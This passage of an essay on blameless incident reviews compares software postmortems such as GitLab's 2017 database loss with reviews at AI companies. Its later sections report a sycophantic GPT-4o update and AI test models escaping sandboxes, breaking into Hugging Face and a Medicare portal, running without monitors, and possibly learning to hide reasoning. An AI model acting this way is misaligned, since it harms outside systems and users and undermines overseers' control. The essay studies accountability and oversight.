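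The copying tool hung without any message. This was normal, because the tool waits until the primary starts sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made that clear. The colleague who knew this was not around. At about 11:30 pm an engineer guessed that leftover files on the secondary were the cause and ran a command to delete the directory, not realising that he was connected to the primary. He stopped the command within a second or two.

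GitLab had four ways to recover the data, and three of them failed:

| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secondary database | The engineers had just emptied it |
| Daily backups | They had been failing because the backup program was older than the database, and the mail server rejected the error messages |
| Disk snapshots | Staff had not enabled them for the database servers, because they assumed the other backups were enough |
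| Copies made for the test system | An engineer had made an extra one about six hours earlier, for unrelated work |

This closely fits Reason's Swiss cheese model. Luckily, the extra copy limited GitLab's loss to about six hours of changes instead of nearly 24. The loss affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains the failure with the "5 Whys", a technique in which reviewers keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause. In one chain of questions, the accidental deletion is the first answer, and the later answers are about the missing documentation, the overload and the abuse-reporting system. GitLab planned to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, because reliable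 recovery protects against many more kinds of loss.

The reviewers did identify some management choices. GitLab ran its whole service on one primary database even though this had caused problems before. It kept the test system on slow disks to save money, so copying the data back took around 18 hours. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because, in the company's words, "there was no ownership".

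GitLab's review did not examine who should have appointed an owner, or why nobody had. "Assign an owner for data durability" was the last of 15 planned improvements. GitLab's chief executive apologised personally to users, which made him answerable in public, but the review did not examine whether he or any other leader had made a poor decision. NHS England's *Being fair tool* has a similar gap.

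The engineer had put his own name in the incident notes, which GitLab later made public. The company said it would remove names in future because other engineers might be less comfortable being named. So many people asked about him that GitLab (2017) published a follow-up post, in which it called him "team-member-1" and thanked the public for its support.

### Measured results and testimony

Google says in its book that it "weathers fewer outages" because of its postmortem culture, but it gives no figures. In a companion workbook chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, Google's engineers say that in their experience a blameless culture makes systems more reliable. They also describe an outage that did less damage because the company had acted on an earlier postmortem. Their account is plausible, and they know the systems well, but they also built their careers around the practice. Google invested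 heavily in better engineering over the same years, so a fall in outages could have several causes.

The most quoted numbers come from DORA, a Google-sponsored research program that surveys software professionals. It uses a classification by the sociologist Ronald Westrum, and IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Technology Organizations* (2021) explains how the researchers adopted it. Westrum studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare and sorted organisations into three types: pathological, where people hide information out of fear; bureaucratic, where departments protect themselves; and generative, where information flows freely because people put the mission first.

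DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023) found 30% higher organisational performance among teams with generative cultures. Nearly 3,000 people answered the survey that year, according to DevClass' *Google-sponsored DevOps survey shows limited benefits of AI, return of elite teams*. They rated both their own culture and their organisation's success, so a happy employee may have scored both highly. Profitable companies may also find it easier to be tolerant. DORA (2023) says on its website only that culture and performance "correlate".

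The survey also did not test postmortems. The six statements in DORA's *Generative organizational culture* cover topics such as shared responsibilities and whether people are punished for bringing bad news. None is about whether the team holds blameless reviews, though DORA recommends them as a way to improve the culture.

Wider reviews of the research are similarly cautious. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 studies of whether software staff feel safe to speak up and admit mistakes. Teams whose staff felt safe tended to report better productivity and software quality, but there was limited evidence that any particular practice creates this feeling or makes it last. *Psychological safety in software workplaces* (2025) found that most studies were surveys and called for research that follows teams over time.

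Researchers have better data on whether teams carry out the fixes they propose. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) examines 477 incident reports written between 2015 and 2024 by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The reports contained 1,362 action items. Wikimedia tracks most of these as tasks, which the researchers compared with a random sample of its other tasks.

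| | Tasks from incident reports | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 810 | 492 |
| Completed | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Abandoned | 10.9% | 19.9% |
| Median time to close | 68 days | 29 days |
| Slowest quarter took at least | 447 days | 133 days |

The higher completion rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of the other tasks were duplicates or invalid. More importantly, 30% of the action items did not link to any task or code. If nobody did those, Wikimedia finished only about half of what its reviewers proposed. Staff gave incident tasks higher priority than other work, but except in a few emergencies, higher-priority tasks did not close sooner. Some fixes waited behind other work, and staff forgot a few because it was unclear who owned them.

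Pope and Sillito did not measure whether the fixes prevented further outages. They counted a change as made once it entered the code, even if it never reached the running system. They studied only Wikimedia, an unusually open organisation, and did not compare it with companies that punish engineers. Like the studies of harm in hospitals, their research does not show whether removing blame makes the system safer.

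A team can also finish its action items without learning much. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) describes engineers discussing an outage triggered by a configuration change. The engineers had fixed specific problems after earlier incidents, but configuration changes kept causing new incidents, and they doubted that the organisation was learning the general lesson.

### Critics within software

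Some engineers who support blameless reviews think companies often run them badly. In The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, an engineer describes teams that record "human error" as the cause and promise to take more care, whereas Allspaw wanted the investigation to start with the error. Other teams stop anyone from mentioning what a colleague did, so they never find out why the colleague did it. The engineer also once worked at a company where a hat passed to whoever last broke the software build. Most people thought it was fun, but the engineer points out that it could easily hurt someone.

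The writer also thinks managers have a point when they ask for accountability. Someone who bypasses three warnings before a destructive command has probably shown poor judgement. But if every example in the documentation includes the option that skips the warnings, the fault is in the system. The writer is in effect applying the substitution test without naming it, since any colleague who followed the documentation would have done the same.

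The writer's other rule, that someone who keeps causing incidents is probably the problem, is less reliable. The engineer who makes the riskiest changes, or is most often on call, will be involved in more incidents than an equally careful colleague. To apply the rule, a manager would need to know how many risky changes each engineer makes and how often similar changes go wrong for others.

Other critics argue that people cannot stop blaming one another just because a policy tells them to. J. Paul Reed, a consultant on software operations, therefore prefers "blame-aware" reviews, in which participants admit the urge to blame and try to see how it distorts their account. His position differs little from that of Allspaw, whose essay accepts that hindsight will keep distorting people's judgement and that they tend to attribute too much to a person's character and too little to the circumstances.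 Being open about blame seems more honest than banning the word, but no good study compares blame-aware reviews with blameless ones.

### How software differs from healthcare

Software companies can adopt the method more easily than hospitals because their circumstances are different:

| | Software company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the harm | Often possible, by reversing a change or restoring a backup | Often impossible |
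| Records | Automatic logs of most actions | Clinical notes, some device logs and people's memories |
| Licensing | Usually none | Doctors and nurses need a licence and can lose it |
| People harmed | Many users, most of them losing a little | A named patient, often with a family |
| Legal risk | Mostly falls on the company, and contracts usually limit it | Lawsuits, professional discipline and occasionally prosecution |
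| Who can punish staff | Almost always only the employer | The employer, the regulator and the courts |
| Outside investigation | Rare, except in regulated industries and for personal data | Regulators, coroners and public inquiries |

Reversibility is probably the most important of these differences. GitLab restored most of its data within a day, and people forgive repairable mistakes much more easily. Software and medicine differ only in degree here, since most medication errors do no lasting harm and GitLab never recovered some of its users' work. Blameless reviews are easiest to defend for the many failures that inconvenience users for an hour.

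Complete logs reduce the need for confessions. A hospital may never learn that a nurse gave a wrong dose if the patient was unharmed and she kept quiet, whereas an engineer's command will usually be on record. This weakens the argument, at least in software, that punishment leads people to hide errors. However, logs do not record what the engineer believed. GitLab's logs could show that an engineer deleted a directory on the primary database server, but only he could explain that he thought he was on the secondary. A company that punished him might never hear that explanation.

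Because software engineers are not licensed, a company can more easily keep a promise not to punish them. If the company decides not to punish an engineer, normally no one else will. Bawa-Garba's hospital, by contrast, could not have protected her from the General Medical Council or the criminal courts. But the lack of licensing also means a reckless engineer can resign and join another company that doesn't know about the recklessness, much like the NHS managers whose careers led to the planned barring scheme.

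The employer's power also makes the promise fragile. Engineers answer to no regulator, but they also have no hearing or appeal outside the company. In most of the United States an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, and it would be hard to show that an outage had influenced a poor performance rating or selection for redundancy. Staff have to trust their managers, who may be replaced.

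The remaining differences make it easier in software to overlook the people a failure has harmed. Google keeps information that could identify users out of its postmortems. This protects privacy, but the harm then appears only as minutes of downtime, failed requests and lost revenue. Nobody in the meeting represents a small business that missed a day's orders. A hospital reviewer, by contrast, has a patient's name on the file and may have to explain the findings to the family and face their anger.

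GitLab treated its users better than most companies do. It streamed the recovery on YouTube, published its mistakes in detail, apologised and asked for suggestions. No law like the English duty of candour required it to explain an outage to the people affected, and low legal risk made it easier to be open. An American hospital that published such a frank account would worry about lawsuits, which is partly why Congress gave hospitals' internal reports legal protection in 2005.

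Users generally cannot demand an investigation either. Companies publish postmortems voluntarily, usually after failures their customers have already noticed, and they choose what to leave out. The programmer Simon Willison collects public postmortems on his blog, including reviews by Cloudflare, Amazon and Google Cloud of large outages in 2025. In another postmortem there, the AI company Anthropic noted that it does not typically share so much technical detail.

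Regulators can intervene in a software failure when the law gives them grounds. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, published its findings and fined the company $12 million for inadequate controls. European data-protection law now requires companies to report many accidental losses of personal data to a regulator. Regulators don't follow up on most other outages, so the company that caused the harm also decides how far up its own hierarchy the review goes.

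Westrum's classification suggests another reason why accountability gets less attention in software. In the version DORA uses, failure leads to scapegoating in a pathological organisation, to "justice" in a bureaucratic one and to "inquiry" in a generative one. Justice therefore ranks below inquiry. This ranking is reasonable for a software team whose mistakes inconvenience users for a few hours, but when a patient dies, the family usually wants both justice and inquiry.

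## Incident reviews at AI companies

AI companies borrowed the postmortem from software engineering and now use it when a model behaves badly as well as when a server fails. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic have published detailed reviews of three such episodes. Each time, the company wrote the main account of its own conduct and decided what to cover.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

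On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The programmer Simon Willison called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but its longer, later one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reminded him of a good outage postmortem.

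OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial in testing. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But some of the staff who talk to each new model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process.

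GitLab's review of its deleted database covered only causes like these. OpenAI's review also described a decision about whether to hold the update back because testers were uneasy or release it because the numbers were good. OpenAI released it, and a week later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

OpenAI did not say who made the decision. Its account uses "we" throughout, so readers cannot tell whether it was a product manager or the chief executive, whether that person had spoken to the testers, or whether a deadline mattered. On the published facts, the launch looks like at-risk behaviour, since somebody had a weak warning and thought going ahead was justified. Marx would coach that person and change the system. OpenAI did promise to change the system, by letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good and by giving testers' opinions more weight.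 Outsiders can't easily check whether it has kept the promise, because a blocked launch leaves no public trace.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update and that its release notes included too little information. It did not mention contacting users whom the model might have encouraged to act rashly, or asking outsiders to check its account.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They give these dates:

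| 2026 | Warning or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed a model communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that models had taken control of an internal system, and began repairs |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
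| 11–13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own models, and it told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

Forlini (2026) emphasised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week what its models had done. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

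OpenAI's technical report attributes the decision of 27 June to "on-call response staff". They are in roughly the same position as the heparin nurse and would probably be cleared under NHS England's *Being fair tool*. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who may stop a test, which implies that the old rules were vague, and nothing suggests that the staff were reckless.

The less visible decision to leave the tests out of automated monitoring probably mattered more. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for misconduct, and it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work. "These monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident," OpenAI wrote. It did not say who had left the tests out or whether anyone had considered including them. It had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure what the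 models could do. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

According to the technical report, early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with hindsight, while according to the summary they "should have". Neither document explains why the late-May observation did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. OpenAI said it was still reviewing the processes behind its response, so the published reports covered the technology in detail but left the conduct of managers for later.

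OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models can use tools. When a severe alert arrives, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Like Thirlwall's protocol for suspected harm, this rule lets staff act before they know who or what is at fault. OpenAI also paused some training of models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. An internal safety group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the work, but OpenAI did not publish any finding by either group about who had made the decisions.

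### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to investigate how the models had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of the models' actions and reasoning. METR published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

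OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover. The warnings in May, the company's own investigation, and its plans for preventing a repeat were out of scope. The only published independent investigation therefore examined the models, not the people who ran the tests.

METR took no payment, although it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models during the work. OpenAI could remove non-public information and also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions.

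METR acknowledged in a footnote that it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement when they drafted and edited, although they stood by their conclusions. Hospital reviewers face a similar temptation to protect the people who talk to them. Unlike METR, which needed an invitation, England's national health investigators have legal powers.

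A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors will get access to some unreleased models, training data and staff. But Inc. Russia reported that one of them, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. The assessors are looking for faults in models and safeguards, and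 none of their reported tasks is to find out who made which decisions.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three tests run in another organisation's environment. A few days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing. Anthropic described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

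Anthropic wrote that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake, and no other safeguard prevented access, so in Reason's Swiss cheese model there was only one slice. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. It had spent the spring tightening its security, and admitted that this work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations.

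In earlier reports, some of them months old, Anthropic had described both of the faulty tendencies it saw in the incidents. By spring 2026 its staff were also creating training exercises faster than its reviewers could vet them, and flawed exercises can teach a model to cheat. In April the company froze all changes to the exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms. Anthropic suspected that the remaining flaws had contributed to the incidents but had not established this.

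The freeze shows that someone at Anthropic was willing to slow down before any outsider complained. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, did not name anyone as responsible for the decisions that failed. The table compares the three reviews.

| | ChatGPT update | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that allowed the harm | Releasing the update despite testers' doubts | Letting a test continue, and running it without monitors | Relying on one layer of defence |
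| Owner | "We" | On-call staff for the first, nobody for the second | Nobody named |
| Earlier warnings | Testers' unease and discussions of the risk | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Earlier reports on the models, and an overloaded review system |
| Main changes | Bad behaviour can block a launch | Compulsory monitoring, and clearer rules for stopping tests | Automatic blocking of escapes, and stricter rules for outside testers |
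| Outside check | None mentioned | CrowdStrike on the findings, METR and Redwood on the models | Review by METR planned |
| People affected | Public explanation | Hugging Face told on 20 July | Not covered in the August account |

All three accounts appeared within weeks of the incidents becoming public and contain embarrassing facts that the public probably would not have learned otherwise. They are more candid about decisions than most of the hospital reviews in earlier sections. The owner's row is the weakest in each, and probably the hardest to fill in voluntarily.

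### The Medicare portal and a late apology

OpenAI then reviewed billions of old test and training runs. In September it published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October. OpenAI rated two of the later incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

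One incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI model that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from government emails:

1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
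2. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for tip-offs from the public.
3. The agency's staff found the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.
4. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

OpenAI knew about the incident for about four weeks before it told anybody in Australia. It found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, so the harm was small, but that also meant OpenAI had little to lose by telling the agency at once.

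On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quoted him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough." He said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. American hospitals that use the CANDOR process already do this. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) also reported an admission that the company's first responses "fell short".

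Services Australia seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI. A patient who receives too much heparin knows that something went wrong, whereas an organisation may never notice that a model has entered its systems. Disclosure matters more in such cases and is easier for a company to avoid.

### Lists of reportable events

No general duty of candour applies to AI companies. Laws on personal data require them to report some breaches, but neither the Medicare statistics nor a flattering chatbot fits those laws well. The nearest equivalent to the never-events list is in a California law, SB 53, which has applied to the developers of the most powerful models since January 2026. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.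 The law lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

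Nobody died or was injured in the incidents described here, and none was a catastrophe on this scale, so only the fourth category could apply to them. A company's lawyers could argue about what counts as a "materially" higher risk. English hospitals have to report a never event even if the patient recovers. SB 53's threshold for reporting is much higher, which prevents trivial reports but would also exclude most of the events that a company could learn from.

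California requires companies to report the worst events, but officials keep the reports confidential, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The Institute of Medicine's plan, by contrast, paired compulsory reports with public results. California has no scheme for less serious events. The companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lets members share information about threats, but outsiders see little of it. A national scheme modelled on aviation would collect near misses like the late-May observation at OpenAI.

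Other laws set shorter deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, sets deadlines that include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But the EU law mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in was driven by an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is unclear whether the EU could have required a report. SB 53 also covers internal use.

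Australia is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### Staff who raise concerns

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors and officers at least quarterly.

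The protection excludes contractors and covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who thought ChatGPT was too flattering would probably not qualify, either because of her job or because flattery is not a catastrophic risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

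The companies also have their own policies, partly because of earlier scandals. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice and later published its policy on raising concerns. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts.

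A policy protects staff only if managers follow it. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, warned internally that the Chinese authorities might obtain the company's technology. OpenAI dismissed him the next year. He said the warning was part of the reason, which OpenAI denied. No court or regulator tested either account. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation from November 2026, reported that concerns about weak internal security had reached executives and the board. Reuters relied on five unnamed people. OpenAI replied that it protects its most sensitive projects separately.

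In both OpenAI reviews, staff had noticed a problem before the harm happened. In one, testers voiced their doubts and OpenAI launched anyway. In the other, an internal team saw the models misbehaving in May, but leaders did not grasp the importance of this in July. Silence was not the main problem in either case, nor was it at Stafford or at Chester, where managers overrode consultants who had spoken up. However, company reviews may understate silence, because a company cannot describe a warning that a frightened employee never gave.

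### Rules for people and rules for models

The published reviews contain no equivalent of just culture's distinction between error and recklessness. Companies have written detailed public rules about what their models may do, and OpenAI is also developing severity levels for model misbehaviour, with a set response to each. The reviews contain no similar rules or responses for a manager who approves an unmonitored test. The companies presumably have internal disciplinary rules, but staff and the public cannot tell from these documents whether ignoring a safety warning would count as misconduct.

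The reviews also mention no consequences for people who repeatedly ignore a safety rule. The staff at Anthropic who dismissed correct warnings come closest to the clinicians that Wachter and Pronovost had in mind. Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning, which is the sensible first step. If someone kept dismissing valid warnings under the new criteria, the company could meet the six conditions for sanctions more easily than a hospital can, because its software presumably records every decision and managers would not need secret observers. But the reviewers were overloaded, so the company would first need to examine the role of the people who set the pace.

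California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million from AI companies for each violation of SB 53. That is about the same as the Medicare penalty for a hospital with $100 million of inpatient payments, but OpenAI is far richer than such a hospital. A pause in training costs a developer much more than the fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training by their own choice.

AI company leaders have answered personally for incidents only to a limited extent. Kwon travelled to Sydney and apologised, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. According to the Associated Press, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes provisions for a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI linked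 its agreements with the four assessors to it. However, it is voluntary, no official can enforce it, and it contains no penalty for executives who break it. The AI industry has no equivalent of the NHS's planned barring scheme.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the defendants are two OpenAI organisations, and no court has tested the claims. Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth and speed before safety. His office also accuses OpenAI of ignoring signs that models had escaped. If the case reaches trial, lawyers may be able to question executives under oath about decisions that the company's reviews did not attribute to anyone.

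An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This is close to a substitution test for companies and, like the test for nurses, it excuses everyone when those being compared share a bad practice. Anthropic had also left many tests without live monitoring, so an executive at either company could pass the substitution test by pointing to the other.

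### Should reviewers avoid blame?

The main argument for protecting companies that report incidents is that their reports are scarce and useful. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also said its models had broken into real systems during testing. Each disclosure gave other developers a reason to check their own tests and some idea of what to look for.

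The legal response could discourage the next review. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states. Bonta's office uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its models at least 80 times. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that a firm has nothing to admit if it does not search its old records. METR's footnote shows that even independent investigators feel this pressure.

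But these disclosures were only partly voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI accepted responsibility, and could probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually. OpenAI told Australia about the breach a month after documenting it, when it faced little risk of punishment there. It is not clear that a promise of no blame would have led OpenAI to report sooner.

Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, object to calling the models "rogue" or "misaligned" because those words shift attention from how managers designed the tests to how the models behaved. An investigation framed that way could end up helping the company defend itself. OpenAI's own findings partly support this argument. Axios reported that the company's training had sometimes rewarded the behaviour behind the incident. People chose those rewards, the difficulty of the tests and the level of monitoring, even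 if nobody foresaw the result. The models' behaviour still needs study because other developers may see the same thing, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The two arguments mostly concern different people. The early warnings came from testers, researchers and monitoring staff, who did not set the launch date or decide how much to spend on monitoring. A company can protect them without protecting the executives who made those decisions. However, executives also decide whether the company publishes a review, and fear of punishment could lead them to publish fewer. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory and to punish concealment and delay more severely than the incident itself, as England's 2015 never-events policy tried to do. Regulators could also offer AI companies something like the NASA scheme that spared pilots a penalty if they reported promptly, although the pilots were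 reporting their own slips and a company would be reporting the results of its policies.

### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

Hospitals treat millions of patients, so researchers can estimate rates of harm and see whether they change. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, and they have published few detailed reviews. The 80 incidents at OpenAI are hard to interpret because the company found many of them by searching old records. Another company might report fewer because it searched less, as Edmondson found with hospital units. None of the reviews shows that the changes reduced incidents, and most of the changes are less than a year old.

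Small numbers cause other difficulties. Vanderbilt can wait for three reports about a surgeon before his chair shows him the folder, but an AI company may not be able to wait for a pattern if the third incident could be far worse than the first. Confidentiality is also difficult to guarantee, because readers of California's anonymised summary will have only a few companies to choose from and may well recognise an incident.

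AI developers, like other software engineers, do not belong to a licensed profession. One drawback is that an engineer who refuses to run an unsafe test has no professional code to cite and no regulator to support her, which matters more in AI than in ordinary software work. SB 53 protects some people who report dangers, but it does not give anyone a professional duty to refuse.

The largest difference from a hospital review is that a model, not an employee, took the harmful action. A hospital depends on the nurse's own account, but an AI company has records of what the model did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. METR's researchers could read these records, but there were so many that they had to rely on other AI models for much of the analysis, and they described those models as often unreliable.

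These records could become less honest too. Anthropic tries not to train its models on their written reasoning because it worries that they would learn to hide their reasoning. In April 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally done this in a fraction of its training runs, and it changed its systems to reduce the risk. It also modified its new training monitor so that models would not learn to evade it. Leape similarly argued that punishing hospital staff leads them to hide errors. The other reason for not punishing honest error is fairness to the nurse. This has no obvious equivalent when the company corrects a model, but it does apply to the on-call staff who let the test run on 27 June.
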